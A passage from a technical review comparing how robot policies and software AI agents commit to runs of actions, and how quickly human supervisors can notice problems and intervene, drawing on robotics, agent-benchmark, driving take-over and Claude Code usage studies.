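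These policies have a commitment horizon of one, but they respond to old information. In a run of 10 steps, each action is based on an observation that is 0 to 9 steps old, or 4.5 on average. A random delay of 0 to 9 steps gives the same average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore show that a robot can do without open-loop runs, but not that it can do well on fresh observations alone.

Their result held when they sent the robot 15 to 20 commands a second, but at 50 to 60, delays no longer worked as well as chunks. Performance improved a lot when they treated blocks of five commands as single actions. They suspect that people correct their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so a recording at 50 commands a second contains short stretches that belong together. If so, a fast robot still benefits from carrying out runs of commands that last about a tenth of a second.

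### Imitating people who remember

People demonstrating a task remember what has just happened, while many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera images. Researchers call a demonstrator *Markovian* if each action depends only on the present situation, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on the past. People are always somewhat non-Markovian. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer. Demonstrators moved the gripper to the handle, paused for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled.

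Suppose the pause always lasts ten images that look the same. In the training data, the demonstrator keeps waiting after nine of them and moves after one. A policy with no information about how long it has waited may copy these proportions and move with probability 0.1 each time it looks. It then waits for ten looks on average, but about once in 24 attempts it waits for more than 30. If it instead starts a long run of actions just before the pause, it can copy the whole pause and the movement after it without counting.

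Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters in four simulated robot tasks: screwing a leg onto a table, pushing a T-shaped block into position, fitting a gear among other gears, and completing four kitchen chores, such as opening the microwave. Their policies received two images, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. Within each task, the researchers changed only the demonstrations. One set came mainly from people, and the other came from programs or trained policies that acted only on information the learner also had.

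With human demonstrations, success on all four tasks followed the familiar upside-down U, rising and then falling as the robot carried out more actions between looks. With Markovian demonstrations, success was highest when the robot looked after every action, and it fell almost steadily as the runs between looks got longer. Although no objects in these tasks moved by themselves, frequent looks helped because the robot missed sockets, or the table slid while the robot was turning the screw.

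Scripted demonstrations are more regular than human ones, so they might also be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, Zeng and colleagues changed their table-leg program so that some of its behaviour depended on a hidden plan or count, including pauses of up to 16 steps and a varying number of attempts to line up the leg. The upside-down U appeared again with these changes. When these policies used short runs, they typically kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it. In the kitchen, a robot on its way to the light switch turned towards a knob and hit something.

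They then tried to reduce compounding errors directly on the table-leg task. One way was to collect more data, since a policy that has seen more situations is less likely to end up in an unfamiliar one. With only 100 Markovian demonstrations, the best run length was 4 steps, which suggests that compounding errors matter when data are scarce. With 200 or more, it was a single step, and increasing the number of demonstrations to 1,000 changed little.

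The other way was HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation). A person watched recordings of the policy's failed attempts and marked when each began to go wrong. The scripted expert completed the task from there, and the policy trained on these corrections. Zeng and colleagues did three rounds of 40 corrections each, separately for runs of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 steps. The curve shifted slightly towards shorter runs for policies that imitated the Markovian expert, and didn't noticeably shift for the others. The corrections fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but not the endless pauses and repetitions, because the corrections came from the same expert with the same hidden counts.

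If missing memory is the problem, more memory should remove the need for long runs. Zeng and colleagues gave policies between 2 and 20 past images of the table-leg task. With 200 human demonstrations, policies with 2 images did best with runs of 6 steps, while those with 16 or 20 images did best with runs of 1 or 2 steps. The trend was the same in the other simulated tasks and in two tasks with real robot arms, which were tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper. The table gives success rates in percent, from 20 attempts each.

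| Past images | Pill, runs of 2 | Pill, runs of 4 | Pill, runs of 8 | Paper, runs of 2 | Paper, runs of 4 | Paper, runs of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

At ten actions a second, runs of 8 last 0.8 seconds and runs of 2 last 0.2. The robots did best with long runs when they remembered 2 images and with short runs when they remembered 8. It is much less certain that the longer memory raised peak success. For the paper, the best result was 17 successes out of 20 with 8 images and 16 with 2. In the simulated table-leg task with 1,000 demonstrations, the best rates were 93.2% with long memory and 90.6% with short memory, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors with 500 attempts each. The safer conclusion is that longer memory let the robots look four times as often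 without losing skill.

Memory also causes problems. A policy with a longer history is more likely to encounter combinations of images that were absent from its training data, or to learn misleading patterns from the past. When Zeng and colleagues increased the history from 8 to 12 images, success fell on both real tasks, and in one version of the T-pushing task it fell substantially as memory grew. Lazzati and colleagues consider policies with long histories typically very poor, and doubt that memory alone would replace the other benefits of chunks.

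### Which cause matters more?

The Tool Hang experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a difficult case for Zeng's team because longer runs helped even though the demonstrator was Markovian. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, the policy learned from only 100 demonstrations, and with that many, runs of 4 steps also did best in their own Markovian tests. Second, the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. They argue that if the training data left out its failures, the remaining demonstrations might no longer have been Markovian.

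The shortage of data is the more convincing reason. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, removing failed attempts changes which states appear in the data but not which action goes with each state. Removing them might leave gaps, which would again make compounding errors worse. Repeating Tool Hang with several hundred demonstrations from an expert that rarely fails would be a good way to settle the question.

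The amount of data may also explain a disagreement with Lazzati and colleagues. They estimated how non-Markovian the human demonstrations were for each of the 90 Libero tasks and found that this had little relation to how much chunks helped. In some tasks, chunks helped a lot even though old observations barely improved a policy's predictions of the demonstrator's actions. But Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task, and with so few, Zeng and colleagues would also expect compounding errors to matter.

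Each side's evidence covers only part of the question. Zhang and colleagues proved their result for predictable, stable systems and for learners that meet certain mathematical conditions, so the proof can't establish how large the effect is in a working robot. Zeng and colleagues compared the two causes directly in only one simulated task. Their real-robot tests had no Markovian demonstrator and covered only three run lengths, and their error bars omit the variation from retraining the same policy. Together, the results suggest that compounding errors matter most with small datasets, and that missing memory is the main reason for long runs with larger datasets.

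### When the objects move

In all of these tasks, the objects moved only when the robot moved them. Li and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology studied π0.5 with objects that moved by themselves, including a can rolling towards the robot and cubes on a conveyor belt.

In two sets of simulated tasks, one running at 25 steps a second and the other at 30, the best prediction horizon was one second of motion. The best commitment horizon was less consistent. The two versions tested on the conveyor belt in the first section were snapshots of the same policy at different points in training. The snapshot taken after 1,000 rounds did best with runs of 5 steps, succeeding in 71% of 45 attempts, while the one taken after 5,000 rounds did best with runs of 15 steps, succeeding in 67% of 45.

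The later snapshot needed longer runs because it hardly moved during the first few steps of each chunk. If it looked again after 5 steps, the scene had barely changed, so it planned the same slow start again and never got past it. The task, the robot and the type of model were the same for both snapshots, so the need for longer runs must have come from the training. Changing the length of the runs helped the early snapshot as much as further training did. Its success rate was 49% with runs of 10 steps. Extra training with rewards raised this to between 64 and 69%, slightly below what it reached with runs of 5 and no extra training. A method that chose the length of each run automatically never beat the best fixed length.

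Whether the robot kept moving while it computed mattered even more. In *synchronous* execution, the robot finishes a run, stands still while the policy computes, and moves again. In *asynchronous* execution, it computes the next chunk while still moving. On the conveyor belt with runs of 10 steps, the synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of attempts, and the asynchronous methods in 60 to 75%.

Waiting for predictions also slowed the robot in another of their tasks, putting a cylinder on a cube. With synchronous runs of 50 steps, the robot needed 3 predictions and 7.0 seconds. With runs of 20, it needed 7 predictions and 8.3 seconds. The four extra predictions added about 0.3 seconds each, roughly how long the robot waited for a new chunk. The formula for people who move and wait, $T \approx T_0 + nd$, also fits the robot. One asynchronous method took 6.7 seconds whether it made 4 predictions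 or more than 27.

On a belt moving at 5 centimetres a second, a cube travels 1.5 centimetres during a 0.3-second wait. A synchronous robot waits each time it looks, so looking more often can make it less able to catch the cube. Most comparisons of the methods used only 15 to 20 attempts per setting, and people moved the can and another target, a cup, by hand. Small differences between the methods therefore mean little, but the gap between 20% and 60% is too large to dismiss.

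### Real-time chunking

Asynchronous execution can make a robot jerk when it switches from one chunk of actions to the next. The robot keeps following the old chunk while the policy computes a new one, so it has moved by the time the new chunk is ready. The new chunk may also begin with a different plan. The delay is often long compared with a single step. Black, Galliker and Levine cite 321 milliseconds for a version of a large robot model that its developers had optimised for speed. At 50 steps a second, the robot takes 16 steps in that time.

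Their solution, *real-time chunking*, borrows from image editing, where a program can fill in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. Here the known part is the movement that the robot is about to make anyway. In one of their examples, the prediction horizon is 16 steps, the delay is 4 steps, and the policy starts on a new chunk every 5 steps. The method works as follows:

1. While the robot is moving, the controller takes a new observation and starts computing the next chunk in the background. It estimates the delay from earlier ones.
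2. The robot will carry out the next 4 actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method freezes these actions and uses them as the first 4 actions of the new chunk.
3. The next 7 actions also exist in the old chunk, but there is still time to change them. The method pulls them towards their old values, strongly at first and then less and less. The weight is 1 for the frozen actions, 0.71 for the next action, 0.19 three steps later and 0.01 for the last of the seven.
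4. The old chunk has nothing for the last 5 actions. The policy generates them from the new observation, as a continuation of the rest.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the fifth action, and the process repeats.

*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) divides the chunk into three parts, $H = d + r + s$, where $d$ is the frozen part, $r$ is the part that is increasingly free to change and $s$ is the new part. The length of $d$ depends on how long the policy takes to compute. If something in the scene changes just after an observation, up to $s$ steps pass before the next observation and another $d$ before the robot can respond to the change. In the example, $s + d$ is 9 steps, or 0.18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

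A new instruction to the policy takes effect only after the same delay, but an emergency stop can take effect sooner because the controller can still discard the frozen actions.

With real-time chunking, a robot struck a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it made the same movements 20% faster than with synchronous execution. The Karlsruhe conveyor-belt results also support joining chunks smoothly. Real-time chunking did as well as a method that took about a third as long to deliver its first new action, and a method that fits a smooth curve through old and new movements did best. However, Zeng and colleagues object that such methods tie new actions to old ones, so the robot responds less freely to what it has just seen, even if it looks more often.

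### Is the gain from long runs inherent?

Robots' need to carry out several actions before looking again seems to come mostly from present designs. The same robot doing the same task could need long or short runs of actions depending on its memory, the demonstrations it learned from or when its training stopped. If the need were inherent, it would have remained when researchers changed these. The evidence is strongest for simulated tasks with at least 200 demonstrations and weaker for real robots, where it comes from a few tasks and a small number of attempts.

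Better training can't remove the delay caused by computing time. If a policy needs 0.3 seconds to turn an image into a movement, whatever the robot does during those 0.3 seconds must be based on older information. But this only justifies a commitment of the same length as the delay, and faster computers or smaller models will shorten the delay.

For a robot already in use, the long runs may still be necessary. In the pill task, the success rate of the policy with 2 past images fell from 75% to 50% when its runs went from 8 steps to 2. If an operator shortens the runs to make the robot more responsive and changes nothing else, the robot may spill more pills. To make it both responsive and reliable, the developer would need to give the policy more memory and enough demonstrations to learn to use it, let the policy compute while the robot moves, and then measure again which run length works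 best.

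## What do software agents gain and lose by batching actions?

Software agents have a simpler reason than robots to batch actions. Before each separate action, a large model has to reread the whole conversation and write its next move, which takes seconds and costs money. An agent that issues five actions in one decision avoids four of these delays and their cost, but it takes the last four actions without seeing the results of the earlier ones.

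### From single calls to whole programs

Early language-model agents took one action per decision, so their commitment horizon was one action. *ReAct* (2022) set this pattern, in which the model writes a short thought in plain language, takes one action, such as a search, and reads the result before writing its next thought.

A year later, researchers tried writing the whole plan first. In the method of Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, a planner lists every step before any tool runs and uses placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. For example, it might plan to search for a film's director, call the result E1, and then search for the birthplace of E1. Other software runs the steps and fills in the placeholders, and a final model call turns the results into an answer. Averaged over six sets of questions, this took 64% fewer tokens than ReAct's loop and raised accuracy by 4.4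 percentage points. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

Planning before seeing any results improved accuracy. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each method on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. Bad search results often misled the step-by-step agent, and it sometimes alternated between two failing tools until it ran out of space. The planner avoided these loops, but some of its plans rested on wrong expectations. For example, it would plan to read a person's age from a page that didn't give it. These experiments used GPT-3.5, so the loops are weak evidence about current models, but wrong expectations can spoil any plan that a model makes before looking.

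Xu and colleagues also describe a task poorly suited to advance planning, in which an agent in a simulated room full of drawers, shelves and cabinets has to put a vase in a safe. A planner that can't look around the room must list every place the vase might be, while an agent that looks as it goes can stop searching when it finds the vase.

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that runs independent steps at the same time and can revise its plan after seeing results. To compare the market values of Apple and Microsoft, it starts both searches at once and waits for both to finish before dividing. It was up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct and up to 6.7 times cheaper.

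Agents that operate a screen went through a similar change, from single clicks to lists of clicks and then to programs. OpenAI still supports a tool through which the model returns an ordered list of clicks and keystrokes, but for GPT-6 Astra it now recommends that the model write code to control the mouse and keyboard. A program can contain loops, conditions and any number of actions. However, in its sample code, OpenAI instructs the model to "check the screen after a short group of actions".

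A program is also harder to vet than a list. With a list, the developer's application performs each click and can refuse one beforehand. The clicks in a loop don't exist until the program runs, so the environment that runs the code has to enforce the limits. Anthropic's feature for calling tools from scripts doesn't let those scripts call its computer-use and browser-use tools.

### Twenty lookups, counted three ways

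The 20 expense lookups in Anthropic's example show where the savings come from. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up $C$ tokens and each lookup adds $r$ tokens to the conversation. An agent that makes $k$ lookups one at a time needs $k+1$ model calls, the last of them for the answer. In total, the model reads

$$(k+1)\,C + \frac{k(k+1)}{2}\,r$$

tokens, a simplified version of a formula by Xu and colleagues. The second term grows with the square of $k$ because the model reads the first result again in every later decision.

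The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. $C$ is 3,000 tokens, $r$ is 1,000, and a script together with its short output is 700. An ordinary decision takes 3 seconds, writing a script or a list of 20 calls takes 8 seconds, and a lookup takes 1 second.

| Method | Model calls | Input tokens | Seconds | Lookups per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup at a time | 21 | 273,000 | 83 | 1 |
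| A list of 20 calls, run in parallel | 2 | 26,000 | 12 | 20 |
| A script, one lookup after another | 2 | 6,700 | 31 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from making 2 decisions instead of 21, which a plain list of actions is enough to achieve. The script saves more tokens because it filters the results, so the model reads a few lines instead of 20 expense reports. If the script ran its lookups in parallel, it would also finish in 12 seconds.

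Batching cuts the bill by less than it cuts the token count, because providers charge less for text cached from an earlier call. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of giving tools to office agents. When Claude Opus 4.8 called tools directly in a simulated software company, 92% of its input tokens came from the cache.

When results are very short, a script can take more tokens than a list of parallel calls. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models with tools that returned their inputs. Scripts needed longer instructions, so they used fewer tokens than lists only above about 26 calls. At 48 calls, a script took 3,535 tokens and a list took 5,097. Claude Sonnet 5 issued every call in lists of up to 70 but never issued all 100 in a list of that length, though it could make all 100 calls with a script. GPT-5.6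 Sol did not have this problem.

### Savings and accuracy in practice

Anthropic reports that on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, scripts reduced billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies, scripts also left scores unchanged but raised the cost by about 8%. Agents on τ²-bench make only one or two calls per turn, one after the other, so a script has almost nothing to combine and its setup adds to the cost.

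An engineering post by Anthropic describes a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Most of that comes from loading tool descriptions only when the agent needs them, which an agent can do without batching actions. The post also gives an example closer to batching, in which an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one application to another. Sending the transcript through the model could add 50,000 tokens, while a script can transfer it directly.

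Anthropic sells this feature, so the comparison by Mak and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, is a useful outside check. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 654 tasks, some in the simulated company and some in banking, consulting and law. In the simulated company, scripts cut Opus's tokens per task from 945,000 to 406,000 and its time from 5.1 minutes to 3.2, and raised its score from 45% to 53%. In the other three comparisons, tokens fell by 15 to 48%, the time per task hardly changed, and scores fell by 2 points or less. The scripts typically contained only two tool calls, which may explain why they saved so little time.

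Scripts also failed more often than single calls. In the simulated company, 65% of scripts reported success, compared with 93% of single calls. Two independent calls that each succeed 93% of the time would both succeed 87% of the time, so the extra calls in a script don't fully explain the gap. The models probably also made mistakes writing the scripts or handling errors partway through. On the professional tasks, scripts had an 86% success rate, about what one would expect from pairs of single calls.

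Mak and colleagues got the best results by giving the model a command line, where it can chain several commands in one decision. Scores were 22 to 25 points higher than with direct tool calls in the simulated company, and 5 to 7 points higher on the professional tasks. Batching is unlikely to be the main cause, because a command line also lets an agent do things that no tool on a fixed list can do, and scripts that could call only those tools brought no comparable gain.

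Patel and colleagues found larger effects on accuracy. The three GPT-5.6 models did 4 to 11 points better with scripts, while three older OpenAI models did 20 to 27 points worse because they wrote line breaks in a form that made the code crash. For calls that build on each other, scripts took roughly half the time on most models. But the tools in this test never returned real results. When one step needed the circumference of a circle, the model calculated it and wrote the number into the script. The test therefore measures how well models write calls, but not how they respond to unexpected results.

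### Ending a batch at the right place

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, 2026) describes a model that batched about 40% of its actions on two sets of desktop tasks, with an average of 3.1 actions per batch. At those rates, 100 actions take about 73 decisions.

In one example, the model issued 21 actions at once to fill in an email and open the window for choosing an attachment. It could predict each step, since text typed into a field normally appears there. It stopped at the attachment window because the next click depended on what the window contained. The team found that the model usually ends a batch when it needs a new screenshot, the output of a command, or the text of a dialog or error. The team picked these examples, so they don't show how often a batch goes wrong.

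Another task was to score at least 100 in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. The cacti keep moving while the model thinks, so deciding on each jump separately would be too slow. Instead, the model wrote a program that took screenshots, located the obstacles and pressed the jump key. Early versions looked for dark shapes and failed when the game switched to night and the colours reversed. After several revisions, the program ran for 60 seconds, jumped 50 times and scored 156.

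The model was committed for that whole minute, but the program based each jump on a new screenshot. A program can therefore act closed-loop while the model that wrote it acts open-loop. But like a self-triggered controller, the program responds only to changes that its author anticipated.

Filtering data in a script carries a similar risk. Suppose one of the 20 employees has claimed expenses in yen. A script that compares plain numbers would report this person as far over budget, and the model would see only the script's short summary. It might have noticed the currency if it had read the full report.

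### When the screen changes before the click arrives

Even a single action can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four events: the environment changes, an observation reaches the agent, the agent commits to an action, and the application receives it. Depending on the order of these events, an agent can fail in four ways:

- *Missed:* the evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
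- *Stale:* newer evidence arrives before the agent commits, but the agent still acts on the old observation.
- *Invalidated:* the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when the application receives it.
- *Late:* the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

A faster model would help with late actions, but an agent that ignores new screenshots while it thinks can still click in the wrong place.

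Chen and Wang measured the damage by giving agents the same changing screenshots under two conditions. In *Replay*, an answer that fitted the first screenshot still counted, however long the agent took. In *Live*, the action had to fit the screen when it arrived. One agent succeeded 96% of the time in Replay and 29% in Live, so most of its failures in Live came from the screen changing while it was deciding.

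In one task, the agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. At 4 pixels a second or faster, a click aimed at the balloon's original position missed in all 100 trials. Chen and Wang then kept the model call and timing the same but updated the pending click to the balloon's latest position just before the agent committed, and all 100 clicks hit.

They also tried restarting the model with a newer screenshot. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

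| What changed while the model was responding | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifted at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifted at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumped once, then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting more than doubled the response time, so at 2 pixels a second the agent always missed where it would otherwise always have hit. Restarting worked only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. Updating took about a thousandth of a second.

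An update helps only if the agent's chosen type of action is still right. In a simulated trading task, the signal switched from buy to sell while the agent was deciding, so correcting the order required a new decision. Chen and Wang also wrote separate update rules for each task, and an agent on an unfamiliar website would have no such rule ready. The rise from 0 to 100% therefore shows how much a fresh observation can help when a suitable rule already exists.

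These experiments involved one pending action at a time. In a batch, the agent commits to all the actions at once, so more can change before the later ones run. Suppose a form takes 21 actions, each decision takes 5 seconds, each action takes half a second, and a disruptive pop-up appears every five minutes on average.

If the agent decides on each action separately, filling in the form takes about 115 seconds, with a 32% chance of a pop-up in that time. Sending the actions as a single batch takes 15.5 seconds and reduces the chance to 5%. But if a pop-up appears, the step-by-step agent makes at most one wrong move before detecting it, while the batch sends an average of about 14 actions to the wrong window. Batching therefore makes disruption rarer here but much worse when it happens. The harm also depends on which actions go astray, since fourteen letters typed into a search box do no damage,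 but pressing Enter in the wrong dialog might delete a file.

### Preparing the response in advance

Chen and Wang's method leaves an action open to change until the last moment. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, took the opposite approach and had the model choose its responses before anything happened. Their *pre-compiled policy trees* work as follows:

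1. While the screen is quiet, the model writes a small set of branches. Each has a condition to look for on the screen, an action authorised in advance, and a deadline.
2. A simple program compares successive images of the screen and calls the model when something changes.
3. The model names the branch that matches the new image, or answers that none does. This takes much less time than working out an action.
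4. The program carries out that branch's action if the deadline hasn't passed. If no branch matches, it does nothing and the agent plans again.

In the main test, a prompt specifying one of three keys appeared for 650 milliseconds. An agent that worked out its response after seeing the prompt succeeded in 21 of 42 trials, while the same model with a prepared tree of conditional actions succeeded in 33. An agent that carried out a fixed sequence without looking at the prompt never succeeded. The improvement came from committing to several conditional actions and taking one quick look to choose between them.

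Agents with trees generated 3.2 times as many tokens as agents that reacted to the prompt, and they needed about 2.4 seconds of quiet beforehand to write the tree. An ordinary batch saves computation by skipping observations, while a tree uses more so that the agent can act a fraction of a second sooner when timing matters. The agent acts within about a third of a second of the prompt, so a person who objects to the action would have to say so after the tree is written but before the prompt appears.

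The benefits were also limited to certain models and tasks. Dong and colleagues found them in two closely related models. A third model chose the right branch only 39% of the time and did not benefit. On 39 tasks from another benchmark, agents with trees solved 6 and agents without them solved 7. Agents with trees did better when the model could list the possible responses beforehand, and worse when the task took several steps or when a necessary value or position appeared only later.

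### Which tasks suit batching?

Batching works well when the model can write the later actions without reading the results of the earlier ones, or when a few lines of code can make the choices in between. Examples include looking up 20 records and filling in a familiar form. The savings are largest when the results are long and the model needs only a small part of them.

Batching helps little when an agent makes only a few calls and each depends on thinking about the last, as on τ²-bench. It is a poor choice on an unfamiliar website or on a screen that changes by itself, unless a program can follow the changes. Many tasks mix both kinds of work. An agent paying invoices could look up all of them in one script, then read the results and make each payment as a separate call. That would keep most of the savings and put a boundary before every step that is hard to reverse.

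The best batch length is less clear. Robotics researchers have measured success at many run lengths, but these software studies mostly compare one format with another, so developers can't learn from them whether ten clicks at a time is worse than five.

These results suggest that shorter runs of actions reduce a software agent's performance less than they reduce that of a robot with little memory, such as the one in the pill task. On realistic software tasks, agents were usually about as accurate with direct calls as with scripts, to within a few points, although Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8 points lower with direct calls in the simulated company. Outside fast-moving tasks such as the dinosaur game, shortening an agent's batches to give people more chances to step in will mainly increase token use and waiting time.

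## How quickly do people notice a problem and act on it?

A boundary every few seconds is little help to a person who takes a minute to realise that something is wrong. Responding to a problem has four parts: noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the first section's timing condition, $t_{\text{decide}}$ covers both understanding and deciding. In that section's bank-transfer example, a user who has noticed the wrong name must still understand that the money is about to go to a stranger, and then decide whether to stop the agent or correct it. Researchers have measured such responses most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time.

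### Taking over from an automated car

The driver of a partly automated car must take control when the system reaches its limits. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how long this takes. Take-over time was measured from when the car gave a warning or a hazard appeared until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies had 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators, and yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions.

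The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, but this measures the spread between experimental conditions and is a poor guide to how much individual drivers differ.

In one experiment listed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), young drivers facing an urgent hazard in dense traffic took an average of 3.52 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Take-over times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this experiment followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, about one driver in a hundred would need more than 7 seconds, and a system designed around the average would give them too little time.

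The table shows what slowed people's responses when Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study. Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Compared with | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only visible* | Warning by sound or vibration | 1.41 |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 |
| Phone or other device in hand | No device in hand | 1.33 |
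| Eyes closed beforehand* | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 |
| First take-over | Second take-over | 1.00 |
| No warning | Warning | 0.58 |
| Other traffic* | No traffic | 0.49 |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | No other task | 0.29 |

Drivers with more time used more of it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. The averages therefore reflect both how fast people could act and how much they hurried. In the most urgent conditions, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

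Take-over time measures only the driver's first push on the pedal or turn of the wheel, so a short one doesn't mean that the driver is safe. Some drivers with little warning responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. One earlier review called less than 7 seconds of warning too short for a fully distracted driver, and another called 10 seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, so much longer warnings can be counterproductive.

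### From driving to software

These delays don't carry over directly to software. They differ even between simulators and real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. The parts of the response also take different amounts of time. In one experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the warning. A person at a computer can press Esc almost at once, but may need a long time to work out what a command would do.

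Most drivers in these studies also received a warning, and the right response was usually to brake or steer. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder may give no warning, and its output may look the same as when it deletes the right one. Researchers also left out drivers who never responded, which makes the average response look faster than it should. So 2.7 seconds is probably far too optimistic for someone supervising an agent without an alarm.

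The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. A person working in another window should notice a sound sooner than an on-screen message, and a person who has stopped an agent before should be quicker the second time.

Batching can leave a user too little time to intervene, even at the optimistic response time of 2.7 seconds. Suppose a bank transfer becomes final three actions after the first sign of trouble. With the times assumed for the web form in the last section (5 seconds for each decision and half a second for each action), a step-by-step agent takes 16.5 seconds to complete those actions, so the user can easily stop it. If the agent sends the three actions as one batch, they take 1.5 seconds, and the transfer is final before the user responds.

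### Watching for rare problems

Without an alarm, the user has to keep watching, and people do this badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for at most about half an hour on a source of information where very little happened.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of chemical plants and aircraft cockpits automate whatever they can because they consider human operators unreliable. They leave the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, a job Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible". But people can't watch for rare faults for long, and the better the system works, the rarer the faults are. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

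Taking over is also difficult. Operators lose skills they don't practise, yet they need more skill than usual when something has gone wrong. They also need to know what the process has been doing. In plants under manual control, some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must rely on very little information.

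This affects redirects more than halts. A user can stop a coding agent on suspicion alone, but has to know what it has already changed before telling it what to do instead. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown as the simple solution for processes that can stop safely. Manual shutdown is adequate if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response.

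The half-hour limit applies less directly to coding agents, because the screen usually shows activity. A user may see dozens of commands in a few minutes, nearly all of them harmless, and the difficulty is staying alert for a harmful one.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study, cited in the first section for typical run lengths, also shows how Claude Code users divided their attention. It measured *turns*, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

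New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

People trusted the agent more and also interrupted it more, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervised it. A user who is asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action.

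Some of the rise could therefore happen without anyone watching more closely. Suppose users object in 10% of turns. With prompts on, they refuse at the prompt in 6% of turns and interrupt in 4%. With prompts off, they interrupt in all 10%. If the share of turns without prompts goes from 20% to 40%, interruptions go from 5.2% to 6.4%. With these invented numbers, turning prompts off explains about a third of the observed rise. The rest could come from closer watching or from harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as another possibility.

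Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. When an agent recognises that it is unsure and asks, the user doesn't have to notice the problem first, but an agent that is confidently wrong carries on without asking.

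None of this shows how many errors people missed. If users interrupt 9% of turns, they might be catching nine-tenths of the problems in an agent that goes wrong in 10% of turns, or three-tenths of the problems in one that goes wrong in 30%. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also doesn't report how long users took to step in after something went wrong.

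Anthropic's later publications update only some of these findings. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) counted actions instead of minutes. One prompt led to about 10 actions on average. In a typical session, it led to about 5 for a novice at the task and about 12 for an expert. In August, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer as the default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The 20% and 40% figures date from when users had to turn off approval prompts themselves, so they probably understate how much Claude now does without a person's approval.

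### Approval fatigue

An approval gate removes the time pressure because the agent waits for an answer. The user also knows when to look. But the gate works only if the user reads the request, and people who see many harmless requests may stop reading them (*approval fatigue*).

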